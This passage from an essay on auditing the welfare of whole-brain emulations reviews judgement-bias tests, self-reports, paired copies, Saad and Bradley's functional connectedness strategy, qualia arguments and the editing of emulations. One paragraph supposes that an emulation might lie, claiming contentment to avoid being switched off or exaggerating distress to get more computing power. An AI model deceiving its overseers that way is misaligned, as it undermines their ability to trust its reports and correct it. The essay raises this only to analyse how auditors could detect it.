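The shaken flies avoided the mixture more, as the researchers had predicted. The paper doesn't state the direction of the difference for the shock smell, but its other statistics are consistent only if more of the shaken flies approached it. This suggests that the shaken flies' memory of the training may simply have faded a little. Such flies would go towards the sugar smell less and the shock smell more. They might also avoid the mixture more, because the flies treated it much like the sugar smell. Deakin and colleagues reply that shaken flies still chose the sugar smell far more often than untrained flies did. That rules out a complete loss of memory but not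 a partial one. They also say they can't tell whether flies experience anything. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, a review from 2026, identifies no other judgement-bias study in fruit flies.

Results in other animals also have more than one possible explanation. In the first animal version of the test, rats kept in unpredictable conditions were slower to press a lever for food when they heard an ambiguous tone. But in *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity*, Parker, Paul and colleagues (2014) found that rats in unpredictable housing made fewer "pessimistic" choices than rats in normal housing, and also seemed less anxious in two other tests. The unpredictable housing may have been better for these rats than the researchers expected, or all three tests may have measured something other than mood. The researchers had no independent way to find out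 how the rats felt.

*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) raises a more basic doubt, based on experiments with bumblebees. Strang and Muth taught bees that one colour between green and blue meant sugar and that another meant plain water, then gave some of the bees an unexpected sip of strong sugar solution. As in earlier experiments, these bees visited a colour between the two trained ones more often than the other bees did. But when Strang and Muth offered colours on the far side of the sugar colour, the bees given the sip tended to visit one of them less often. General optimism should have made them more willing to try unfamiliar colours on either side of the sugar colour.

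Strang and Muth explain the result by peak shift. An animal that has learned to avoid one colour often prefers colours slightly further from it than the rewarded colour is. The sugar seems to have weakened this tendency, which moved the bees' preferences back towards the in-between colours. When they changed the training to eliminate peak shift, the difference between the groups disappeared. An emotion could still have altered the bees' preferences, but a simple change in how they generalised from their training would be enough to explain the result.

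Researchers can check the test against reported feelings only in people. In *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 516 people judge online whether striped patches tilted left or right. One direction was worth a notional £4 and the other £1, and some patches tilted so slightly that people could only guess. People who reported more anxiety or depression made fewer "optimistic" guesses, meaning guesses of the £4 direction, but only slightly fewer. A person who scored ten points higher on the anxiety questionnaire, roughly the gap between no symptoms and moderate ones, would make about 3 percentage points fewer. Men and women differed by 7 percentage points. A single test score would therefore be a poor guide to one person's mood.

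Davidson and colleagues accept that if the relationship is really this weak in people, researchers can't conclude much from the results for animals. They add that inaccurate questionnaires could have made it look weaker than it is. Drug trials in animals have given equally uncertain results. *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, a meta-analysis, found that mood-altering drugs shifted animals' responses by an average of 0.24, on a scale where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.53, so the true average could be zero. Results also varied widely between drugs and studies.

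An emulation would have to learn in order to take the test, and the virtual flies described so far largely can't. It would also have to reproduce whatever lets a mood influence a decision. Davidson and colleagues fitted their data with a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. In more anxious people, the evidence drifted less strongly towards the £4 answer while they were deciding, but they didn't start closer to the £1 answer. The team had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. But if the bias arises during the decision, an emulation with the right wiring could still show no bias, regardless of its mood, because its makers had left out the chemical signals that adjust those circuits.

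### Asking a human emulation

A faithful emulation of an adult human could answer questions. Doctors rely on patients' reports to locate pain and judge how bad it is, and Davidson's team checked the judgement-bias test against questionnaires. For people who can't report their pain, such as infants and some people with dementia, doctors use scales based on behaviour, and emulated animals would need something similar.

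Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a battery of tests, based on behaviour, reaction times and self-report, to measure how closely a human emulation matches the original person. A high score isn't always the right result, because an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same reasoning, an emulation of someone with depression would probably report depression from its first day. An auditor should compare its answers with those the person gave before the scan. Otherwise, the auditor might wrongly blame the emulation's new surroundings for the depression.

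That comparison becomes less useful over time. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and goals. They suggest running the first battery of tests right after the upload, before such changes build up. Later tests could show how the emulation was adapting to its new life, though it would be hard to tell whether a change came from a poor environment or from being an emulation at all.

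Emulations might also have reasons to lie. An emulation whose operator could switch it off might say it was content, and one that wanted more computing power might exaggerate its distress. Linssen and Koene point out that test designers can catch some of this by including questions that reveal inconsistent or exaggerated answers, and can check how reliable the answers are by comparing two halves of a questionnaire. An emulation would still pass both checks if it lied consistently, or if its operator had trained or edited its answers.

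Even an honest report has a limit. A faithful copy of a human brain would include the circuits that turn an injury into the words "that hurts". It would say the words for the same functional reasons as the original person, whether or not it felt anything. Let $R$ be the report and $F$ the possibility that the emulation has feelings. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(\text{not } F \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid \text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)}$$

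If a faithful emulation would make the report whether or not it had feelings, the first fraction on the right equals one and the report doesn't change the probability that it has them. Someone who thought beforehand that the emulation was 30% likely to have feelings should still think so afterwards. A functionalist would object that a complete functional copy without feelings is impossible, but would already have been confident that the emulation had feelings before it spoke.

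Reports would be much more useful for comparing conditions. If the emulation has feelings at all, and its reports depend on them as the original person's did, then an auditor who hears "this room is unbearable" and "this room is fine" knows which room to change. The emulation's complaints would be the most detailed evidence available, and an auditor who ignored them could miss problems that no inspector would think to look for, such as food that has lost its taste since the last update. Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity, and the same applies to assessing welfare.

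### Running the same mind twice

An operator could copy an emulated mouse, give nesting material to only one copy, and compare the two. The copies would begin with the same memories, temperament and condition, so the nesting material would be the only difference in how they started. This kind of experiment is impossible on a farm, where researchers who compare cows in wide and narrow stalls can never see how the same cow would have fared in the other stall. Linssen and Koene describe a related use of copies, in which operators run versions of an emulation with different technical settings to see whether its test results change.

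Identical copies would also improve the other tests. A mouse that has heard the same ambiguous tone several times may learn that nothing follows it, but an operator could use a fresh copy for each trial. The operator could also test six copies of the same mouse from the same starting state, requiring a different amount of effort for a reward from each, so that neither tiredness nor the order of the tests affected their choices.

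Two copies might still drift apart by chance if the emulation includes random events or magnifies small differences. The operator would therefore need to run several pairs, including some in which both copies had the same environment, to see how much they differed for no reason. But extra copies of one mouse can't show how other mice would respond. If an operator copies $m$ different mice and runs $n$ pairs of each, the uncertainty about the average effect across mice is

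$$\text{Variance} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is how much the effect varies between mice and $\sigma_w^2$ is how much it varies between pairs of copies of the same mouse. Suppose both equal 1. A thousand pairs from one mouse give a variance of about 1. Ten pairs, each from a different mouse, give 0.2, which is five times better with 20 copies instead of 2,000.

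Comparing paired copies doesn't make a doubtful measure valid. It could prove that removing the nesting material makes an emulated mouse pace more, but the auditor would still have to decide whether the pacing was a sign of distress.

No one has published a welfare test with paired copies, but an unpleasant test would raise an ethical problem. If the emulation can suffer, the test may make it suffer, and each copy tested may suffer separately. If it can't suffer, the result has no bearing on its welfare. An auditor who ran the test because no one knew whether the emulation could suffer would be accepting the risk of harm on behalf of every copy.

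A version of the fly experiment could use 100 copies of one emulated fly, with the operator shaking half of them. If the operator trained each copy separately, the experiment would involve 100 minutes of training with shocks and 50 minutes of shaking. Training the fly once and then copying it would reduce the training with shocks to one minute, but all 100 copies would still remember the shocks, and the 50 minutes of shaking would remain.

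Some tests avoid punishment in training. Parker's team trained their rats with two rewards, and Davidson's study used the difference between £4 and £1. The mink experiment mostly let the animals choose, although the researchers later shut them out of the pool and withheld their food for a day. An auditor could use reward-based tests first and allow unpleasant ones only where the result might change how the operator treats many emulations. The number of copies should also be limited, because the usual restraints on animal experiments, such as the cost of buying and housing the animals, would largely disappear.

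An operator could stop the copy in the worse environment as soon as the result was clear. But Ziesche and Yampolskiy count a digital mind's possible interest in not being deleted as part of its welfare, alongside its interest in not suffering. An auditor who approved a test would therefore have to decide beforehand what would happen to the copies afterwards.

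## Whether internal states can show that an emulation is suffering

An auditor who distrusts an emulation's behaviour could look at its emulated neurons instead. The operator can read the state of each one exactly, which no scanner can do for a living brain. But the auditor would also have to know which readings indicate suffering. If a log recorded that 40,000 neurons fired together at noon, the auditor might still not know whether the emulation was in pain.

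Researchers can compare a person's brain activity with what the person says about their pain. Their instruments record only part of that activity, so an auditor would have to interpret a complete record of the emulation using incomplete findings. Those findings would also come from living brains, and someone would have to show that they apply to software.

### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022 the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed the most developed attempt to deal with this problem, a strategy they called Access, Monitor, Prevent. They wrote it as a rule for creating digital minds, so applying it to welfare audits is an inference. It would be an outcome-based approach, because it judges a digital mind by its states.

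Saad and Bradley saw no easier way to tell whether an emulation is suffering. Theories of consciousness range from the view that even electrons are conscious to the view that human consciousness is an illusion, and nobody knows which is right. Behaviour is no substitute for a theory, because people can compare behaviour with feelings only in their own case, and they know that they sometimes suffer without showing it.

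The "access" part is a condition for creating the system. An operator may create an advanced digital system, meaning one that might well be conscious, only if the system passes the functional connectedness test. A system passes if the laws of nature would allow someone to turn a normally functioning human into it through a series of small replacements, while keeping the same fine-grained functional organisation throughout. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, and "fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system can do. Each step may replace at most a tenth of the system. Nobody has to carry out the replacements, and the human need not exist. A normally functioning human is a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, drugs or technological changes to the mind.

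Once the system is running, the operator monitors it for functional markers of suffering. These include what it says and does, and any patterns of brain activity that neuroscientists find alongside suffering in people. Saad and Bradley assume that people never suffer without at least one such marker. They count an experience as suffering only if it is unpleasant and causing it is bad, other things being equal. The burn of a chilli that someone enjoys would not qualify, so an auditor would need more than a record of pain signals to show that an emulation is suffering.

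The operator can prevent suffering by shielding the system from stimuli that would cause it or by changing how the system processes them. For example, if an emulated person were terrified of heights, the operator could keep her away from virtual cliffs or alter her response to them. The strategy rules out deleting her "pain centre", because the resulting system would no longer be functionally connected to a normally functioning human.

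An auditor could not verify the test by building the intermediate systems, because they might suffer too and the strategy would not yet permit building them. Saad and Bradley suggest using experiments in neuroscience and biochemistry, together with computer models, to establish that each artificial part performs the same function as the neuron it replaces. Much of the audit would therefore have to happen before the emulation first ran.

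### The dancing qualia argument

The test matters only if passing it is evidence about experience. Saad and Bradley base that link on a thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

Suppose surgeons could replace a person's neurons with silicon chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Suppose also that the person sees an apple as red, but an all-silicon copy would see it as blue. Now compare the systems with 10% of the brain replaced, 20%, and so on. Two adjacent systems in this series must have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes could not lead from red to blue. The surgeons could install both versions of the circuit that differs between those two systems and connect them to a switch. Each time they flipped it, the apple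 would change colour for the person. But both circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the person would notice nothing and go on talking about a red apple. Chalmers finds this so hard to believe that he rejects the idea that the copy would see blue.

Saad and Bradley set out the argument in seven steps, where DS is the digital system and H is the human:

1. DS is functionally connected with H, a normally functioning human. This is the result of the test.
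2. DS is itself a normally functioning cognitive system, since it has H's organisation.
3. If DS functions normally but has very different experiences from H, then a normally functioning system could have "dancing qualia", which are large changes in experience that it completely fails to detect. The switch shows how.
4. So if DS has very different experiences from H, dancing qualia are possible in a normally functioning system.
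5. It is implausible that they are.
6. So it is implausible that DS has very different experiences from H.
7. So, plausibly, if DS is conscious, its experiences are similar to H's.

The limit of a tenth keeps the same person in place throughout. If the switch replaced half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare. But using several steps leaves room for small differences to add up. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in experience that a person could fail to notice, and $n$ the number of steps. Assuming that differences in experience can be measured on some scale, the argument shows at most that

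$$\text{difference between DS and H} \le n\,\delta$$

If the replacement takes ten steps, the copy's experience could differ from the original's by up to ten times the largest unnoticeable change. Chalmers accepts that a copy might see dark red as a slightly darker red. He adds that if colour depends on one small area of the brain, surgeons could replace that area in a single step, so the copy's experience of colour could hardly differ from the original's.

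A gap that is harmless for colour might matter for pain, because ten unnoticeable increases could turn comfort into mild discomfort. Saad and Bradley reply that an operator doesn't need to know exactly what a system feels, as long as a human in the same state would be far from suffering. They would also prefer a stricter version of the strategy, allowing only states that clearly indicate an absence of suffering. An auditor applying this version would treat an ambiguous reading as a failure.

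### Why the argument claims less than functionalism

Functionalism, in the sense that Saad and Bradley use, implies that any two systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, but their argument covers only systems that could be turned into one another by gradually replacing parts. Their example of a system it doesn't cover is an antimatter copy of a person. The copy could have the same organisation as the original, but nobody could swap its parts into the original one by one, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that the copy feels pain where the original feels pleasure. A digital system built from materials that disrupt living tissue could fall outside the argument for the same reason.

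Chalmers draws the broader conclusion that a system's organisation determines its experience. Saad and Bradley avoid relying on this conclusion because experts disagree about functionalism, and a mistake could lead people to overlook suffering on a huge scale.

They also conclude only that the experiences are similar *if* the system is conscious. Chalmers thinks the switch also rules out an unconscious copy, because at some point between vivid experience and none, it would make experience flicker between vivid and tepid. But a switch that turned consciousness off completely might be different because, as Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, nobody would be there to notice the gaps.

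The condition interferes little with the strategy's main purpose. If an emulation shows no markers of suffering, either it has experiences like those of a person who isn't suffering or it has no experiences at all, and in both cases it isn't suffering. An auditor who wanted to certify that the emulation was doing *well* would need more evidence, because an emulation that felt nothing could show every marker of contentment.

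### Would a large change go unnoticed?

The argument depends mainly on the premise that people would notice large changes in their experience, which is open to doubt. Some people say they experience a whole scene in rich detail at every moment, while others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. If their experiences are really much the same, at least one group is badly mistaken about its own experience. People also sometimes fail to notice that they are talking to a different person after a brief interruption.

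The switch is also designed so that the person can't notice a change in experience. Suppose, to simplify, that the front of the brain tracks visual experience through signals from the visual areas at the back. If a new circuit at the back sends exactly the same signals, the front can't detect any change, whatever has happened to the experience.

Chalmers answers a version of this objection in his related "fading qualia" argument, which Mogensen says he now considers the stronger of the two. It concerns Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. If silicon can't support consciousness, Joe's experience might have faded until he sees tepid pink and hears a distant rumble, yet he still exclaims about the bright red uniforms. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational, conscious person could be so wrong. Critics mention blind people who insist they can see,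 but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is impaired if it is wrong about everything he feels. Calling it healthy because Joe's brain is organised normally assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is the point in dispute. The same objection applies to Saad and Bradley's claim that DS functions normally.

Two other replies are more persuasive. Chalmers observes that the molecules in people's brains change all the time while their organisation stays the same. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experiences might be changing constantly without anyone noticing. Saad and Bradley add that if creatures with a normal organisation could be so wrong about their own experience, it would be a lucky coincidence that evolution produced people who aren't. These replies challenge anyone who merely has a feeling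 that silicon is the wrong material. They have less force against a theory that specifies which material matters, since its defenders can reply that a neuron is still a neuron after ordinary molecular changes.

Carrying out the experiment would not settle the matter, because the subject would report a constant red whether or not the colour had changed. Chalmers predicts this report and thinks it would be hard to dispute as evidence, but it would be no more informative than an emulation's own assurance that it has feelings.

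Chalmers also leaves open the possibility that experiences change when people aren't attending to them, though he finds it unattractive. The argument is therefore strongest for severe pain, which usually takes over a person's attention, and weaker for slight hunger or a dull ache that someone has stopped noticing. An audit should cover those milder states too, because they can last for months.

### Whether a real emulation would pass

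Even if the argument is sound, an auditor must still show that a particular emulation reproduces the right organisation in enough detail. Chalmers expects that neuron-level detail will probably be enough, but adds that a copy must also reproduce other cells, such as glia, if they play an important role. Existing virtual flies are too simplified to pass any comparable test.

A model's size is a poor guide to its fidelity. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion connections, that reproduced resting activity at one six-hundredth of natural speed. Yet researchers can still simulate a worm's 302 neurons only imperfectly.

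The argument has a further gap when an emulation runs slowly. Surgeons could not connect a living brain to a circuit that ran 600 times too slowly, because the circuit's responses would arrive far too late. Chalmers replies that they could use a version running at normal speed, and that it would be odd if speed alone changed what an experience was like.

Ordinary software is also less like a brain than the silicon brain in the story. Each neuron in that brain has its own chip, whereas a computer running an emulation might use one processor to calculate the activity of millions of neurons in turn. Chalmers extends the series of replacements to cover this. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person, then combining their jobs until one person does all the work with the help of written records. He argues that if the pattern of cause and effect survives, the experience should survive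 too. Many people will find this incredible, but he answers that a mass of neurons does produce consciousness, which is just as surprising.

Some philosophers doubt that anything except living cells could fully reproduce a brain's functional organisation. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, because it says only what such a copy would experience if it existed. This reply doesn't help an auditor, because if the doubters are right, no emulation would ever pass the test, and the strategy would forbid creating any that might be conscious.

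The strategy also has trouble with the unfinished versions that precede a working emulation. Bradley and Saad imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma, who begins as an incoherent average of thousands of people's brain scans. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she resembles someone dreaming or in a psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she can think clearly. The finished Emma might pass the functional connectedness test, but the earlier versions would not, because no normally functioning human is organised like them. Those versions might be the most likely to suffer, and markers drawn from healthy people might not reveal their suffering. Gizmodo quotes a similar warning that the first conscious machines could have severe deficits, feel them, and have no one to represent them on an ethics committee.

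### Theories that look beyond functional organisation

Saad and Bradley say their argument is compatible with most prominent theories of consciousness. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its different systems. But they name two theories that conflict with the argument unless supporters of those theories add assumptions.

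According to integrated information theory, a physical system's consciousness depends on how strongly its parts influence one another as a whole. For an emulation, that system is the computer's circuitry, and on the usual reading an ordinary computer has very little consciousness whatever program it runs. The same emulation might be conscious on hardware wired like a brain. An auditor who accepted this theory would have to inspect the hardware, because the emulation's variables could be identical on both kinds of machine.

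Tracking theories hold that what an experience is like depends on which features of the world it tracks. A person's pain might feel the way it does because it tracks damage to the body. An emulated person has no flesh to damage, so her brain could be in the same state while tracking something else, such as values in the software's model of a hand.

Saad and Bradley reply that they reject both theories on other grounds, and that the conflict with the dancing qualia argument is another reason to reject them. This is a fair reply in a philosophical debate, but it is less reassuring as a basis for an audit, since anyone who holds one of these theories could cite the same conflict to reject the auditor's findings.

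Mogensen shows how a biological theory of consciousness could survive the fading qualia argument. Water is liquid H₂O, and another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. Similarly, an experience might be a particular pattern of activity across a brain, so the same pattern in silicon would not be that experience. As surgeons replace more of Joe's neurons with silicon, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it still counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether Joe is conscious. He definitely doesn't have a faded experience, so he isn't wrong about one. Replacing a single neuron never switches off his consciousness, just as losing a single hair never makes a man bald.

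This reply depends on two controversial assumptions, that consciousness has vague boundaries and that a conscious experience involves a pattern spread across the brain. Mogensen presents it as a way to resist the argument and doesn't claim to have shown that silicon minds are impossible. The reply also doesn't undermine the conditional conclusion of Saad and Bradley's argument, because Joe never definitely has an experience different from the original one. If a biological theory of this kind is true, the strategy would lead operators to protect emulations that feel nothing, but not to overlook suffering.

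Consciousness may instead depend on some specific process in living neurons. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a sceptical paper about brain emulation, raises the idea that it comes from the way brains convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation might have to reproduce much finer detail than its makers had planned, or software might be unable to reproduce the process at all.

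### Why an emulated mouse falls outside the test

The functional connectedness test starts from normally functioning humans because people know from their own case what such a human's experience is like. Saad and Bradley make this explicit when they consider starting from other people. They would include some people with psychiatric conditions or under the influence of drugs, but only if others can tell what those people experience. The test can therefore only extend existing knowledge of a human's experience to a digital system.

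An emulated mouse would be organised like a mouse, so no series of replacements that preserved its organisation could connect it with a human. The strategy rules out creating the emulation if it counts as an advanced system, and doesn't apply to it otherwise. Either way, it doesn't help an auditor judge how an existing emulated mouse is doing. This is a serious gap because the first complete emulations will probably be of animals.

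The obvious fix would be to start from a living mouse and argue that an emulated mouse, if conscious, has similar experiences. Saad and Bradley leave the extension to other animals for future research. But the argument depends on the assumption that a rational, attentive subject would notice a large change in its experience and could form a judgement about it. A mouse can't report that cheese has started to smell different, and it may never form judgements about its own experience. Someone could reply that a mouse notices in a simpler way, by reacting differently, but the replacement guarantees that its reactions stay the same. It is less clear for a mouse than for a person that a large change in experience with no change in reactions would be strange.

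Even if the repair worked, it would connect the emulation to an animal whose own experience people have to infer. Let $M$ mean that a living mouse in a given state feels pain, and $E$ that an emulated mouse in the same state does. If the emulation feels pain only where the living mouse would, then

$$P(E) = P(M) \times P(E \mid M)$$

Someone who is 95% sure that a pinched tail hurts a living mouse, and 40% sure that an emulation would share whatever the mouse feels, should be 38% sure that the emulated pinch hurts (0.95 × 0.40). Reading the emulated neurons more precisely could help establish that the emulation and the mouse are in the same state, but it would not by itself change the 95% or the 40%.

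### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, people can act without resolving these probabilities. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes his recommendation to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In the formula, this means acting as though $P(E \mid M)$ were 1. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy and applies it to pinching the tail of an emulated mouse. He doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it.

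The best reason for the principle is that a good emulation would reproduce the brain processes that produce a living mouse's responses to injury. If those processes make the injury painful for a living mouse, the same injury should hurt the emulation too, and nobody has shown that pain requires living tissue. The principle also gives auditors a starting point, because existing rules for laboratory mice require pain relief for certain procedures.

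Bradley and Saad similarly hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. A probability of 38% would easily count as non-negligible, and someone who put it at 5% might still think a virtual painkiller worth giving.

But the analogy is weaker when the emulation is inaccurate. The digital sphinx had a worm's wiring and a fly's body, so an auditor would first have to decide which animal to compare it with. A flawed emulation of a mouse might also be in states that no healthy mouse is ever in. If an error kept its pain circuits permanently active, the auditor could follow every rule for laboratory mice and still leave it in agony. The formula above fails in such a case, because the emulation would be suffering where a living mouse would not. Live Science reports that Sandberg foresees a similar problem with human emulations,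 because poor early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to care for.

Caution could also harm living animals. Some people hope that virtual laboratory animals will replace real ones, but if a laboratory has to follow the same rules for both, it has no welfare reason to use the emulations. Yet with the probabilities above, pinching the tails of 100 living mice would hurt an expected 95 of them, while doing the same to 100 emulated mice would hurt an expected 38. If the emulated mice were identical copies, the pinching might hurt all of them or none, but the expected number would still be 38. An auditor could accept the principle as a minimum standard of care and still prefer the experiment on emulations.

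The principle is also a rule for treating emulations, so it can't validate a measure of suffering. An auditor following it would respond to a marker of pain in an emulated mouse as if the mouse were in pain, whether or not the marker was valid. Sandberg hopes that people will eventually be able to ask human emulations whether they are conscious and in pain. He told Live Science that reasoning alone won't settle the question and that people "have to build these systems". Auditors could well learn from the emulations' answers which internal states go with which complaints. They couldn't learn whether the complaints were about real feelings, because a faithful copy would make the same complaints even if it felt nothing.

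### Resource-based audits need the same link

An inspector can be certain that an emulated mouse has nesting material and that its virtual skin sends signals of warmth, but cannot be as certain about its feelings. Someone might therefore conclude that auditors should check the environment rather than the emulated neurons, since this does not require solving the problem of consciousness.

An inspector checks an emulated mouse's housing and nesting material because they are supposed to be good for the mouse. If the mouse feels nothing, they do it no good, and a perfect score for housing has no more moral weight than a perfect score for the absence of pain markers. This assumes that welfare depends on feelings. Someone who thinks a frustrated preference is bad even if nobody feels the frustration could disagree, but would then have to explain why a preference in software counts. That is equally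 hard to explain whether auditors inspect the environment or the emulated neurons.

If the mouse does feel something, both kinds of audit have to assume how its functioning relates to what it feels. A resource-based audit also has to assume how the nesting material changes the mouse's functioning, which an auditor who reads the neurons can observe.

People give living mice nesting material because they believe mice are worse off without it. Even if high fidelity lets auditors reuse this standard for an emulated mouse, they still have to assume that the emulation would also be worse off without nesting material. This assumption applies Sandberg's principle of analogy to housing standards.

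An operator can provide an emulated mouse with nesting material as a precaution. The operator could be just as cautious about a doubtful marker of suffering by stopping a procedure whenever the marker appeared. In both cases the operator would be acting on the possibility that the mouse has feelings, and a more exact record of its cage would not change how likely that is.

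## When an operator can change the mind instead of its conditions

An operator who sees a sign of suffering in an emulation could improve its conditions or edit the emulation until the sign went away. Farmers have few equivalents to such editing. A lame cow limps until somebody treats her foot, so a herd that walks normally probably has healthy feet.

One exception is dim lighting. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) mentions that farmers have traditionally kept laying hens and turkeys in very dim light to control feather pecking and cannibalism. But studies have also linked dim light to fearfulness and difficulty recognising other birds. Selective breeding is another exception. New Zealand's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee (NAWAC, 2017) warns that selecting animals for docility could produce "stoics", which react less to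 unpleasant situations but still feel bad. This concern comes from *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals* (D'Eath, Conington and colleagues).

Emulations that show less distress without feeling less, or stoics, could appear without anyone being dishonest. Breeders choose calm animals by how they react, so they may get animals that feel less fear or animals that only show less. An operator who kept whichever software updates raised an emulation's welfare scores would run the same risk, and could go through a hundred updates in the time a breeder needs for one generation.

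### Four ways to raise a score

Suppose an emulated mouse can suffer, and it lives in a virtual cage with a bare wire floor. The wire hurts its paws, which makes it limp, and there is nothing to dig in. The operator could do any of the following:

1. Remove the cause of the distress by replacing the wire with deep bedding.
2. Relieve the pain by leaving out the signals from the paws that cause it.
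3. Suppress the sign by correcting the limp in the software that turns the mouse's motor activity into movement.
4. Redesign the mouse so that it no longer minds sore paws or the lack of anything to dig in.

Now suppose that one auditor inspects the floor and another scores the mouse's gait.

| Change | Input audit | Outcome audit | What the auditors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedding replaces the wire | pass | pass | nothing important, if bedding suits this mouse |
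| Pain signals left out | fail, perhaps with credit for pain relief | pass | the first may miss the relief; the second misses that the mouse still can't dig |
| Limp corrected | fail | pass | the second misses all of the pain |
| Mouse redesigned | fail | pass | depends on what counts as welfare |

All four cases get the same gait score, and the last three also get the same floor score. Someone who saw both scores would know that something was odd about those three mice, but not whether the operator had relieved their pain, hidden it or changed what they minded.

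An auditor could detect the third change by checking the emulated neurons as well as the gait, because the pain processing would still be there. But the operator could also edit the record of the neurons' activity.

### Relief and concealment

Sandberg told Ars Technica in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that virtual painkillers might be "way better than real painkillers", because an operator could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. Bostrom explains that rules for laboratory animals include pain relief and suitable housing under "refinement", the duty to reduce suffering in experiments.

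An auditor would have to find out where in the chain from injury to behaviour the operator made the change to tell whether it relieved pain or hid it. If the operator blocks the signals from an injured virtual paw before they reach the brain model, nothing in the brain registers the injury. If the operator changes only the last step, from motor neurons to movement, everything that might produce pain stays as it was. Similarly, drugs that paralyse muscles stop a surgical patient flinching but do not relieve pain. Changes in the middle of the chain are the hardest to judge, because an auditor would need to know which processing the pain depends on.

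Even real pain relief can leave an animal with other welfare problems. Ars Technica observes that Sandberg's suggestion assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. A mouse with numb paws could still be frightened or frustrated. It might also injure itself more, as people born unable to feel pain often do, although this would matter less if the software didn't model lasting damage.

Sandberg suggested to Live Science either giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. Leaving out pain systems creates an animal that can't feel pain, rather than treating one that can. Saad and Bradley draw a similar line when they rule out removing an emulation's "pain centre". The line isn't sharp, though, because a painkiller that nobody ever switches off is hard to distinguish from a redesign.

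### The blind hens

Farm animal ethicists have argued for years about redesigning animals, mostly over a proposal to breed blind hens. Hens in large flocks often peck out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat each other. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reviews the evidence that blindness would help.

The idea came from a 1985 experiment by Ali and Cheng, who compared sighted hens with hens that hatched blind because of a natural mutation. Between 20 and 28 weeks of age, the blind hens laid more eggs, ate less feed and had less damage to their feathers and combs. Physiological tests showed no difference in stress. The blind birds mated poorly, but Ali and Cheng thought they might be under less stress overall and suggested exploring their use in egg production.

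Collins and colleagues tested a different blind strain by comparing 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted chicks from the same parents. They made sure the blind chicks could find food and water during the first two weeks, but the blind chicks still weighed less than the sighted ones at 14, 28 and 42 days. The blind chicks also pecked less at their surroundings, stayed farther apart and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time. Some walked in circles, pecked at the air or gazed upwards, which sighted chicks don't normally do.

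In one test, however, the blind chicks seemed less distressed than sighted ones when Collins and colleagues separated them from their companions for two minutes. The researchers had predicted this because of the chicks' blindness. An auditor who relied on this test alone would have concluded that blindness was good for the chicks.

Sandøe and colleagues also report an unpublished follow-up, in which nearly 30% of the chicks from this strain died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks. Adult hens blind from hatching spent 8.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for hens that had gone blind later and 21.2% for sighted hens. Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably have worse welfare than similar sighted hens. The mutations may have harmful effects besides blindness, which would make blindness look worse than it is. But a breeder would have to use some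 mutation, so side effects count against the proposal too.

Sandøe and colleagues suggest that Ali and Cheng's blind hens may have done well in the comparison because the sighted hens were doing so badly, with high rates of pecking and cannibalism. An operator who redesigned an emulated mouse could make the same mistake by comparing it with an ordinary mouse only when both are kept on bare wire. The redesigned mouse could do better than a miserable one and still be badly off, so the operator should also compare it with an ordinary mouse in good conditions.

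### Would a redesigned mouse be better off?

The hens' problems leave the question of principle open, because another redesign might work as intended. Whether that redesign would improve welfare depends on what welfare is.

If welfare is a matter of feeling, a mouse that no longer suffers is better off unless it has lost more in pleasure than it has gained in relief. A bare floor can't frustrate a mouse that doesn't want to dig, but that mouse can't enjoy digging either. An auditor who looked only for distress would miss this loss. Sandøe and colleagues point out that the loss also doesn't count if welfare means satisfying whatever preferences an animal has, because a missing preference is never frustrated.

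The second view equates welfare with good functioning, which for hens includes health, growth and reproduction. By that standard, the 1985 results looked good except for mating, and the later ones looked bad. The standard is harder to apply to an emulated mouse, which might not grow, breed or fall ill unless somebody programmed it to. "Functioning well" could easily come to mean working as designed, and any successful redesign would then pass because the operator would have written the standard.

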